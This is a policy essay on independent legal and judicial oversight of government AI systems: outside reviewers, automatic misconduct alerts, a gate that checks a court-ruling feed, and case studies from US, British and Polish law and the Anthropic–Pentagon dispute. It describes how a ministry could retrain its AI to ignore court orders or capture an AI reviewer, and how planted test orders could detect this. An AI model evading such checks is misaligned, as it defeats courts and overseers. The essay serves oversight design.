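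The ministry could go further by giving the reviewer a secure connection to its case files. The reviewer could then use its own AI to search for facts against the order, such as payments that an investigator had misread, witnesses who had changed their accounts, or earlier decisions to clear the same person. The judge would receive the ministry's case and the results of a search that the ministry had not controlled. This search could reveal facts that the ministry had left out, which checking the ministry's own statements cannot do.

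The reviewer would need a legal right to this access and a way to know what it was not seeing. An index of all the ministry's databases, kept by an outside auditor, would help. It would also have to search other agencies' records, since the fact missing from the first Page application was in another agency's records. With such access, the reviewer would hold many state secrets and much private information, so it would become a target for spies and would need strict rules on what its staff could search.

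The double lock also depends on the minister personally considering each request. If an AI prepared hundreds of orders and the minister signed them in batches, the commissioner would be reviewing conclusions that no person had reached. For serious orders, the reviewer should require a named official to state which evidence she read and why she thought the order necessary. That official would then be accountable for the order, and the reviewer could question her about it.

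### Forethought's proposal for automatic alerts

A court that rules only on submitted orders will not learn about conduct that nobody submits. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that software automatically report suspicious behaviour by government AI to oversight bodies, ideally "something like FISA courts or Congressional committees." FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law the American court works under. Policymakers would still need to develop the proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it with a court.

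Forethought combines outside legal review with a requirement to log government use of AI comprehensively and give the logs the legal status of federal records. It expects AI systems to be easier to audit than officials because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can search for signs of misconduct. At present they may be harder to audit, since government contracts with AI companies often forbid the companies to retain any data, according to Forethought. In those cases, an overseer would need the government to keep the logs.

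According to ODNI, the American court already requires the government to report every compliance incident it identifies, and can respond by limiting or ending the government's authority to conduct surveillance. Forethought's proposal could build on this role, and reports would no longer depend on an official noticing an incident and deciding to disclose it. If the ministry's AI froze a legislator's account without a ruling, or tried to break into a bank that had refused, the court could hear of it within minutes.

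False alarms could make this unworkable. If software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the ministry's 10,000 daily orders, the court would receive about 100 false alarms a day. After three days, it would have received more of them than the 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches that the American court received in all of 2025. The court would need staff or another AI system to sort the alerts, and a judge might see only those that involved a protected person, such as a legislator, or a pattern across many orders.

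Forethought does not say who would define suspicious behaviour and operate the software. The ministry should do neither, just as it should not decide alone which orders need a ruling. The court would also need powers that the proposal does not specify, including powers to preserve the logs, question officials and suspend an action while it investigates. Without them, the court would learn promptly of an unlawful order but could not stop it.

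## Using a feed of court rulings

With Britain's staffing, judges could rule on only about 20 of the ministry's 10,000 daily orders. But a single court order can forbid thousands of later acts. With a court feed, the gate or the serving AI reads court orders as courts issue them and refuses whatever they forbid, so nobody has to review each of the ministry's orders. The gate is the safer place for this check, because the ministry could retrain its AI to ignore the feed.

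Obeying a court order usually takes less judgment than deciding whether an act is lawful. In *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the American rule that a party must obey an order, however mistaken, until a court reverses it. The rule has narrow exceptions, such as for a transparently invalid order, but the gate should leave those to the courts. It then has to determine only what the order forbids, whom it covers and whether it is still in force.

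Even using a feed of court rulings can be difficult. Nobody appears to have connected one to a government's AI, so the evidence comes from court record systems, the design of AULA, and American lawsuits in which judges and the government disagreed about what an order meant.

### The fields of an entry

For the gate to apply an order automatically, somebody has to turn the judge's prose into separate fields. An entry needs at least these:

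- Court: the court and case number, so that the gate knows which later rulings can change the order.
- Parties: who must obey the order and whom it protects.
- Conduct: the forbidden acts, in the terms the gate uses to classify the ministry's orders. The gate can match "block withdrawals" to a freeze, but not "interfere with a legislator's independence".
- Territory: where the ban applies. A ban on freezing accounts at domestic banks might not cover their foreign branches.
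- Start time: the minute from which the order binds, and the date on which it expires.
- Status: whether the order is in force, stayed (suspended by a court, often during an appeal), amended or overturned.
- Signature: the court's electronic signature, which the gate checks as it would check a reviewer's.

When an order's status changes, the old entry should stay on record. Blycha and colleagues point out that a legal record needs two dates, one for when a provision applied to an act and one for the version in force when somebody evaluated it. Suppose the ministry freezes an account on Tuesday in breach of a ban, and a higher court overturns the ban on Thursday. An auditor who saw only Thursday's status would conclude that the ministry did nothing wrong.

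These fields suit orders that forbid something. A court can also order the ministry to act, for example by releasing money it has frozen. A gate cannot enforce such an order by blocking actions, so the feed would have to assign the task to a named official and notify the court if the official missed the deadline.

### What runs today

American federal courts keep electronic dockets, which list the filings and orders in each case. The public can search them through a service called PACER, and the filing system emails a notice to the lawyers when a judge enters an order. These notices are timely, but the courts design them for people to read.

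The notice for Boasberg's order of April 2025 in *J.G.G. et al v. TRUMP et al* has separate fields for the case name, the case number, the document number and the time of entry, 11.57 a.m. The government's obligations are all in one block of ordinary English. By 23 April, it had to either file a declaration explaining how it would make up for its breach of an earlier order or name the officials responsible. A simple program could read the case number, but identifying the government's two options would require interpreting the text.

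Britain's National Archives publishes judgments in a version of Akoma Ntoso, a standard for marking up legal documents. The markup helps software find a judgment's court, date and paragraphs, but it does not list forbidden acts that a gate could apply. An urgent court order may also take effect long before the court publishes a judgment explaining it.

Services for legislation are further ahead than those for court rulings. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australia's federal register lets software retrieve an Act as it stood on a given date, and the United States has a similar service for federal regulations. New Zealand's service is still a trial version, and Singapore publishes no such interface. Most registers do not send a machine-readable notice when the law changes, and the amended text can appear after the amendment has taken effect. A gate could use these services to check the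 wording of the emergency statute, but not how a court had interpreted it.

Governments have also written some rules as executable code. Since 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to be suitable for digital administration, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law. Most such projects are still pilots and cover precise rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Few court orders about a minister's powers are likely to be that precise.

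### What the legal context clause would add

AULA's legal context clause is the most detailed specification for bringing court decisions into an AI's rules. The drafter lists the AI's activities and the countries where it operates, and identifies the legislation, regulations and court decisions that apply. When the AI proposes an act, its details determine which provisions AULA applies. For the freeze, those details would include the action, the bank's location and the account holder's status as a legislator.

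AULA normally applies the version of legislation in force at that moment, and treats each court decision according to its current status. If a higher court reverses a decision, AULA records the reversal as it would an amendment to a statute. Each verdict includes the identifier and version of every provision applied, so an auditor can later reconstruct the law the AI was held to.

Software can apply a rule without AI judgment only if somebody has coded the rule. For a court decision, AULA either has an AI model assess the act against the decision's text or escalates the act to a person. Compliance with a court order would therefore depend on the kind of AI judgment that a court feed was supposed to avoid. Blycha and colleagues limit this risk by not letting the model overturn a denial that a coded rule has imposed. The model can only block an act, escalate it or require further approval.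 It could still overlook a ban that nobody had coded.

A ministry that drafted the clause itself would also have too much freedom. AULA lets the parties apply an older version of a law, which is sensible in a contract between companies. But a ministry could then apply the emergency statute as it stood before parliament added protections for legislators. Somebody outside the ministry should therefore decide which courts and which versions of the law the clause includes.

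AULA has not moved beyond simulation, and the working interfaces that Blycha and colleagues list in their explanation of the clause do not provide the status of court decisions. Blycha and colleagues suggest that states could eventually publish judicial decisions as AULA instruments, so that overruling a decision would change the rules of every AI whose instruments referred to it. This would be a true court feed, but it is still only a concept.

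### *J.G.G. v. Trump*, hour by hour

On 14 March 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation invoking the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law, against Venezuelans whom his government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Officials began loading some of them onto planes in Texas the next morning, before the White House had published the proclamation. The case that followed is a useful test because a court issued several orders within hours, while the government was still deporting people.

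The times below come from the contempt opinion by Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who relied on flight-tracking data for the planes' movements. The last column is hypothetical because no feed existed.

| Time, 15–16 March | Event | What a feed could have contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 a.m. | Five Venezuelans sue to stop their removal | A pending case but no order |
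| 9.40 a.m. | Boasberg bars the removal of the five for 14 days | A ban protecting five people |
| 5.25 and 5.45 p.m. | Two planes leave Texas during a break in a hearing | The same ban |
| About 6.45 p.m. | Boasberg extends the ban to a class of Venezuelans and says that anyone in the air must be returned | No change until somebody enters the spoken order |
| 7.25 p.m. | His written order bars the government from "removing" members of the class | A ban protecting the class |
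| 7.36 p.m. | A third plane leaves, carrying people the government says it removed under other laws | The class ban |
| 7.37 and 8.10 p.m. | The first two planes land in Honduras | The class ban |
| 8.37 p.m. | The government files a notice of appeal | The class ban, with an appeal pending |
| After midnight | The two planes land in El Salvador, where most passengers go to prison | The class ban, with an appeal pending |

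The morning order was easy to apply because it protected five identifiable people, forbade one act, and came while the planes were still on the ground. The government's lawyer told the court that the relevant agencies had received the order, and officials took several of the five off planes. A feed would work best for orders like this.

*Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* (Boyle, 2026) describes another order about one person. Immigration authorities rearrested a man after a court had ordered his release, and the judge later held three senior officials in contempt. If the system that issued arrest instructions had checked a feed of court rulings, it could have shown the release order before officers went to find him.

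The evening order would have reached a feed too late to stop the first two take-offs. But both planes waited in Honduras for several hours, and the passengers entered the prison more than four and a half hours after the written order. A gate that checked the feed only before those take-offs would have missed the ban. One that checked again before the planes left Honduras and before the handover in El Salvador could have stopped the next step, provided the feed's entry prohibited it.

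### Who would have filled the fields

The main dispute became whether the order forbade the handover. The government argued that the written order barred it only from taking people out of US territory. On that reading it had complied, because both planes had left US airspace before Boasberg spoke at 6.45 p.m. Boasberg replied that "removing" also covered transferring people to another country's custody, because he had explained at the hearing that those in the air had to come back. His written order mentioned the hearing but did not repeat that instruction.

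An entry for the evening order would have required answers to these questions:

| Field | Content | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Court | The federal district court in Washington and the case number | Docket software |
| Parties bound | The president and the other defendants | The court clerk |
| People protected | Noncitizens in US custody whom the government was removing solely under the proclamation | The judge for the definition, the government for the names |
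| Conduct | Leaving US territory, or also a transfer to another country's custody | The judge |
| Territory | Whether the ban continued once a plane was abroad | The judge |
| Start time | 6.45 p.m. or 7.25 p.m. | The judge or a clerk in the courtroom |
| Status | In force, under appeal from 8.37 p.m. | The district court and any higher court that changed the order |
| Signature | Proof that the court issued the entry | The judge or clerk |

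The government's lawyers should not have filled in the conduct field, because they would presumably have entered the reading they later defended. The plaintiffs' lawyers would have had the opposite interest. Software that extracted the field from the written order alone would have missed the explanation given in the courtroom.

A form on which the judge marked separately whether the order covered departure from the country, transfer of custody and people already in the air could have prevented the dispute. Boasberg had about half an hour between the end of the hearing and his written order, which was enough time to complete it. The form may conflict with the written order, so the law would have to state which one prevails. Either side should be able to request a correction, but the entry should be binding in the meantime.

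Someone would also have had to choose the start time. A clerk could have entered the spoken order at 6.45 p.m. and marked it as provisional until the judge signed a written version. Waiting for the signature would have left 40 minutes in which the gate could have released more flights. A provisional entry might contain mistakes and wrongly ground a plane, but that plane could leave later.

Judges have since disagreed about the conduct field. Law Dork, a legal news site, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court called the order "ambiguous" because removal could mean removal from US territory or from US custody. Colorado Politics' *Appeals court shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration* (2026) quotes a later panel's conclusion that the order "said nothing about transferring custody of the plaintiffs". A designer cannot expect software to reliably extract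 the meaning of a word that experienced judges read differently.

However, a gate can treat ambiguity differently from a criminal court. Katsas resolved the doubt in the government's favour because that is the rule in criminal contempt, where a conviction can bring a fine or prison. A gate punishes nobody, so it should hold any irreversible act that an entry might forbid and refer the question to the court. Here, that would have meant keeping two planes in Honduras until the judge said whether his order covered the handover.

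### Appeals and the contempt proceedings

A notice of appeal did not suspend the ban, and the appeals court refused a stay later that month. A gate that treated an order under appeal as no longer binding would have released the passengers at 8.37 p.m., so only a court's decision to stay or change an order should alter what the gate blocks.

On 7 April 2025 the Supreme Court overturned the ban. It held that the Venezuelans had to challenge their detention in the place where the government was holding them, through habeas corpus, a request that a court examine whether somebody is lawfully held. But all nine justices agreed that people facing removal under the Act must receive notice in time to challenge it.

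The Supreme Court's ruling would have needed two entries in the feed, one to lift the block imposed by Boasberg's ban, which the Court overturned, and one to block any further removal without reasonable notice. If a clerk had entered only the first, the gate would have allowed removals without that notice, which the Court had just said were unlawful. The second entry would also have been hard to automate, because the justices required notice within a "reasonable time" without specifying a number of hours.

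Overturning the ban did not excuse an earlier breach of it. On 16 April Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. For a conviction, a court would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that his order was clear and reasonably specific, that the government violated it, and that the violation was wilful. A feed could supply some of the evidence, since a signed entry would establish the order's terms and the gate's log would show when the government received them.

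The proceedings then repeatedly stopped and restarted. Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry* (2026) recounts that an appeals panel paused them two days after Boasberg's finding and threw out the finding in August. In November the full appeals court let that decision stand, but most of its judges made clear that Boasberg could continue. Judges explained in the D.C. Circuit's opinions of November 2025 that the panel's order had no further practical effect and set no binding precedent. A feed that recorded only "contempt finding overturned" would have suggested the inquiry was over.

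Boasberg resumed the inquiry. The government later said that Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, was responsible for letting the planes continue, according to CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*. In April 2026 another panel ordered Boasberg to end the proceedings. The full court set that ruling aside in June, as Eakin (2026) reported in *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*, and heard the case again on 29 September. Its judges often appeared sceptical of the government's arguments, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, more than twenty months after the flights.

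### *Trump v. CASA* and the people an order protects

In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court considered orders blocking President Trump's attempt to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. Lower courts had forbidden the government to apply the policy to anyone. On 27 June 2025, the Court held, six to three, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. It limited the orders to what was necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, and did not decide whether the policy was constitutional.

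An entry therefore has to list the people an order protects as well as the officials it binds. Under a universal injunction, the gate could block the policy for every child, but after the ruling the entry had to identify which children the order protected. Two babies born in the same hospital on the same day might be treated differently because only one mother belonged to a group that had sued. Class actions remained possible, and within two weeks a federal judge in New Hampshire had used one to protect affected children nationwide.

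If three of the forty legislators sued and won an order limited to them, a gate that applied it literally would stop three freezes and let the other thirty-seven proceed, even though the court's reasons might cover all forty. The feed should therefore distinguish an order, which protects particular people, from a ruling on what the law means. The gate can then enforce the order for the three legislators and send the other freezes to a reviewer, who can weigh the court's reasoning. In a country whose constitutional court can strike down a measure for everybody, one entry in the feed could protect all forty.

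The simplest version of this field is a list of names. The Straits Times' *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops* describes a November 2026 order that, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, protects 27 service members. A military personnel system could check each discharge against their service numbers and block any that the order forbids. The underlying ruling would not require the military to accept new transgender recruits, so the system would also have to distinguish a discharge from a rejected application.

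Matching people to a class is harder when the government controls the information about who belongs to it. Boasberg's class covered people whom the government was removing "solely" under the proclamation, and the government said everyone on the third plane was being removed under other laws. A gate could have checked this only if it had a reliable record of the legal basis for each removal. A ministry that could edit those records might take someone out of a protected class by changing one field. The gate should rely on a record made before the court's order and refer any later change to the court.

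Privacy is another difficulty. The plaintiffs in *J.G.G.* sued under their initials, and a public feed could not safely match those initials to passengers. The court would need to send the plaintiffs' identities to the gate through a protected channel, while the public entry showed only the initials.

### What silence means

Courts rule only on disputes that somebody brings to them, so most of the ministry's new orders will never reach a court, and those that do will usually get there after the ministry has acted. For almost every order, the gate will find no ruling in the feed. The designer has to decide whether the gate should then treat the order as permitted or its legality as uncertain.

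Suppose the gate treats the absence of a ruling as permission. The ministry orders the forty freezes on Monday morning, two days before the vote of confidence. No court has considered whether the emergency statute covers legislators, so the gate finds no ban and allows the orders, as specified. The banks act within seconds. The legislators discover the freeze when their payments fail. Their lawyers go to court that afternoon and win on Tuesday evening. The gate then blocks further freezes, but the forty accounts stay frozen until the court's order reaches the banks and they release the money.

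This reading also rewards secrecy and speed, because the feed stays empty until someone knows enough to sue. Even a person who sues may not get an order in time. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Urges Congress to Intervene After Brutal ICE Arrest and Deportation* describes a woman from Guinea whose petition was pending in a Colorado court in October 2026. The government had its deadline to respond extended to 14 October and deported her to Ghana on 12 October. The judge did not order the government to facilitate her return until weeks later.

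In 2013, an immigration judge barred a woman's removal to Guinea because she risked persecution there. A gate that compared her flight's destination only with the territory listed in the feed's entry for that order would have allowed a flight to Ghana. Ghana has since tried to send her to Guinea. To block the flight, the entry would also have needed to forbid removal to Guinea through another country, and the feed would have needed to include immigration judges' orders and orders more than ten years old.

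Now suppose the gate treats the lack of a ruling as uncertainty. It holds the freezes because no court has approved them, and the legislators keep access to their money before the vote. But no court has approved this morning's permit renewals or supplier payments either, so applying this rule to every order would stop nearly all of the ministry's work.

The list of orders that need a ruling resolves most of the difficulty. If the feed shows no court ruling on a permit renewal, the gate can treat that as permission, since an auditor can correct a mistake. If it shows none on a freeze of legislators' accounts, the gate should treat that as uncertainty and require a reviewer's approval. The feed can then block the freeze but never replace the approval. The sample policy for the freeze already requires that approval, so it needs one more condition, that no court order forbids the act.

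The gate should also record why it found no ruling blocking an order. A court may have refused to block an earlier freeze only because the legislators sued in the wrong place. The Supreme Court overturned the ban on deportations in *J.G.G.* on that ground, which did not make the deportations lawful. A ruling may also be missing from the feed because the connection failed or the government withheld publication. If the court numbers its entries and regularly signs a statement of the latest number, the gate can detect a gap and hold serious orders until the missing entry arrives.

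The feed should also list pending cases. If a legislator has asked a court to stop the freeze, the gate could hold the freeze until a judge has read the request. In *J.G.G.*, the plaintiffs had asked by 10.15 a.m. for an order protecting the whole class. A hold based on that request would have kept their fellow passengers in Texas until the evening hearing, unless the judge lifted it sooner. The hold should be short and apply only to acts that are hard to undo. Otherwise, anybody could stop the ministry's work by filing a hopeless claim.

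## Keeping the reviewer independent

A minister who cannot get the freeze past an honest reviewer can try to replace the reviewer, cut its funding or control what it reads. No AI reviewer of government orders appears to exist, so there are no cases of one being captured, but governments have often gained control over courts, legal advisers and watchdogs.

### What a ministry could capture

| Target | How the ministry could use it | Sign of capture |
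|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Choose loyal reviewers, remove difficult ones or leave seats empty | Dismissals soon after refusals, long vacancies |
| Budget | Cut staff or computing power until orders pile up, then demand an exemption | A growing queue although no more orders are arriving |
| Model updates | Retrain an AI reviewer or edit its instructions | Different rulings on old test orders although the law is the same |
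| Legal sources | Delete an awkward judgment from the reviewer's library | Differences between that library and the official records |
| Signing keys | Sign its own approvals | Approvals at the gate that are missing from the reviewer's log |
| Supply of facts | Leave out evidence that helps the target | Audits that find undisclosed evidence in the ministry's files |
| Publication of rulings | Hold back refusals | Gaps in the numbering, or rulings that people know of but cannot read |

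A captured reviewer could rule fairly on permits for years and give in to the minister only on the legislators' accounts, so its refusal rate would hardly change. The lawyers who write planted orders should therefore include some that the minister would want approved. They could also write pairs of orders that differ only in whom they target, such as a freeze on opposition legislators' accounts and an identical freeze on government legislators' accounts. A reviewer that refuses only the second is favouring the government.

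The quickest way to undermine a reviewer's independence is to dismiss the reviewer. In January 2025 President Trump removed about seventeen inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again. A duty to give notice only delays a dismissal. To prevent one, the law has to allow dismissal only for misconduct or with another body's consent.

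In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. A leader can reasonably want advisers he trusts, but a reviewer is not independent if the leader can dismiss him for refusing to approve an order.

A government can also disable a reviewer by appointing nobody. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. By then, nearly 3,800 cases were waiting. The designer should let members stay until their successors arrive, or let another body fill a seat that has been empty for several months.

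Existing reviewers have some of these protections. In Britain, removing a Judicial Commissioner normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. But commissioners serve three-year terms that the government can renew, so one who wants to stay has a reason to avoid annoying it. Their office is also funded by the Home Office, whose minister issues many of the warrants they review. Judges of the American surveillance court serve a single term of up to seven years and then return to their ordinary courts, so they have less to gain from pleasing the government. However, the Chief Justice alone chooses them.

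In Federalist No. 79, Alexander Hamilton explained the danger of controlling a judge's pay: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." An AI reviewer has no salary, but it needs a budget for computing power and for its governing body's staff. The legislature could set that budget for several years and add a fixed sum for each order received, so that the ministry could not overwhelm the reviewer by sending it more work.

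### The Office of Legal Counsel's interrogation memo

A reviewer can be compliant because of how it was appointed, even if nobody gives it instructions. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed was a senior member of al-Qaeda. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on prisoners abroad. The White House and the CIA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for a binding opinion.

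On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed a memo drafted mainly by his deputy, John Yoo. They concluded that physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death. They took this wording from the definition of a medical emergency in statutes on health benefits. They also argued that the torture statute might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president had ordered as commander in chief. In a separate memo that day, Bybee approved ten interrogation methods, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

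Jack Goldsmith took over the office in October 2003 and came to regard the general memo as badly reasoned. He withdrew it in June 2004, shortly after the press obtained it, and resigned at the same time. In his memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he explains that the timing made the withdrawal hard for the White House to reverse, because overruling him would have made his resignation look like a protest.

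The withdrawal changed less than it seemed to. Goldsmith had left the approval of particular methods in place. His successor, Daniel Levin, issued a new memo in December 2004. In it he dropped the extreme definition but wrote that the office's earlier conclusions about specific practices would remain the same. In May 2005 the office again approved waterboarding. President Obama told officials in January 2009 not to rely on these opinions, and the office withdrew the later ones that April.

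The lawyers had some excuse, because they wrote less than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials feared another attack and no court had settled how the statute applied to interrogation. The Justice Department's ethics office concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled that finding in 2010. He found instead that Yoo had shown poor judgment, and thought that Yoo's strong convictions about presidential power had clouded his view of his duty to his client.

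According to Margolis, Yoo believed what he wrote, so an investigator looking for a corrupt instruction from the White House would have found none. A president can get favourable rulings by appointing lawyers who already agree with him. Having several bodies choose the reviewers is a better defence than a ban on improper pressure.

The memos also protected the people who relied on them. The Obama administration said it would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith on the office's advice. A false approval can do more harm than no ruling, because it may remove the threat of punishment. The law should deny this protection to officials who withheld facts from the reviewer or helped capture it.

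### Executive Order 14215

On 18 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties." No employee may present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States without permission from the President or written permission from the Attorney General. The order also brings agencies that Congress designed to be independent, such as the Federal Trade Commission, under closer White House supervision.

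Its supporters start from the Constitution, which gives executive power to one elected President and tells him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He cannot do that if every official acts on a personal reading of the law. Without a final authority inside the executive, two agencies could enforce contradictory rules on the same company, or government lawyers could take opposite positions in court. Voters can hold a President responsible for a legal position, but they cannot vote out an agency lawyer. Parts of the practice are also old. Attorneys General have issued legal opinions since the early republic, and in 1979 President Carter told agencies to take many of their legal disputes to the Attorney General.

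Critics object to extending this authority to independent agencies and to the President's own opinions, which need not come with reasons from the Office of Legal Counsel. They also fear that civil servants will stop raising doubts. The order does not bind judges, and it includes the usual clause requiring officials to apply it consistently with the law. But it gives employees no guidance for cases where the President's reading seems plainly wrong and no court has ruled. Democratic Party committees challenged the order's application to the Federal Election Commission, but a judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because they had not shown that the order was about to affect the commission.

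The case for a single legal position is strong when the executive speaks to a court or a company, but much weaker when a reviewer has to judge the President's own order. If the reviewer worked for the executive, the President could order the freeze and also issue the legal interpretation that required the reviewer to approve it. An AI reviewer run by executive employees would have the same problem, because those employees might have to put the President's interpretation into its instructions. An American reviewer would therefore need to be outside the executive, probably in the courts.

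### Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

A reviewer outside the executive can still lose its independence if rival governments fight over its seats. The Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, elects the fifteen judges of the Constitutional Tribunal to nine-year terms. In October 2015, shortly before losing an election, the governing majority chose five judges. Three were for seats that became vacant before the new Sejm met, and two for seats that became vacant afterwards.

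President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of them. The new majority, led by the Law and Justice party, declared all five elections void and chose five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of these in the early hours of 3 December. Later that day, the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had validly filled three seats but had no right to fill the other two. Law and Justice could therefore fairly accuse its opponents of trying to pack the Tribunal, but it responded by taking all five seats, including the three that had been validly filled.

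In late December the Sejm required at least thirteen judges to sit in major cases, and two thirds of them to agree before the Tribunal could strike down a law. The Tribunal's president allowed only twelve judges to hear cases, so the Tribunal could not reach thirteen without admitting disputed ones. On 9 March 2016 the twelve struck down the new rules. The government said they had ignored the law on how they should sit, and refused to print the judgment in the official journal, where a judgment has to appear before it takes effect. It printed this judgment and two others in June 2018, with a note that the Tribunal had issued them unlawfully.

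Control over publication was useful to the government even after the Tribunal's membership had changed. In October 2020 the Tribunal ruled that abortion for a severe foetal defect was unconstitutional. After mass protests, the government waited until January 2021 to publish the ruling. In *A.R. v. Poland* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found that the resulting uncertainty about the law had violated the rights of a woman who was pregnant during those months.

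European courts have also ruled on the appointments. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of the judges elected to seats that were already filled was not a "tribunal established by law". It relied on the same defect in *M.L. v. Poland* (2023), which concerned another woman affected by the abortion ruling. On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Commission v Poland* that the Tribunal did not meet the EU's requirements for an independent and impartial court, because of irregularities in appointing three judges and its president. It also found that the Tribunal had breached EU law by rejecting its primacy and the Court's authority.

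The Tribunal's defects remained after these rulings. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, and in March 2024 the Sejm resolved that those defects made the Tribunal's decisions unreliable. Donald Tusk's government then stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments. It had better legal grounds than the previous government but used the same method, so the force of a ruling again depended on who controlled the official journal.

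An AI gate would have done no better, because every ruling could have carried the Tribunal's genuine signature even if an improperly appointed judge had cast the deciding vote. The reviewer should therefore publish its own rulings, and the gate should accept them directly from the reviewer. The law also needs a quick way to challenge an appointment before the new member's first ruling, since years of doubtful rulings are hard to undo.

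### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department concerns who sets an AI's limits when no independent reviewer exists. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. The usage policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the models.

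In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened either to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions or to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of sensitive systems.

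The government argues that the law and elected leaders should limit the armed forces, and that a supplier should not add further limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Soldiers cannot safely depend on a tool if a company might have to approve its use during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said military authority belonged to the commander in chief and the department, not to a technology company.

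Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to particular operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because legislators had not foreseen it. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

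Neither position provides independent legal review. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the department's own lawyers would first decide what was lawful, and Executive Order 14215 would bind them to the views of the President and the Attorney General. A court could correct them only if someone learned of the use and sued, which is unlikely with secret surveillance. Under Anthropic's terms, a private company would forbid two kinds of use whether or not they were lawful. An outside legal authority could rule on disputed surveillance without giving the supplier a veto, but it could not make Claude more reliable or fill gaps in the law.

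Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached different results:

| Issue | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
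|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252: the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Section 4713: the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motive |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
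| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that the department was free to choose its suppliers but not to impose such broad penalties. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The department had kept negotiating after calling Anthropic a threat, and Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". The appeals court's majority drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who noted that the department had awarded Anthropic a contract and sought more work with it while the company was publicly campaigning for AI safety. The department acted only when the contract talks failed.

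Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the appeals court. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the statute do. She warned that a broader reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (petition quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that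 the full court would probably rehear the case, since the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

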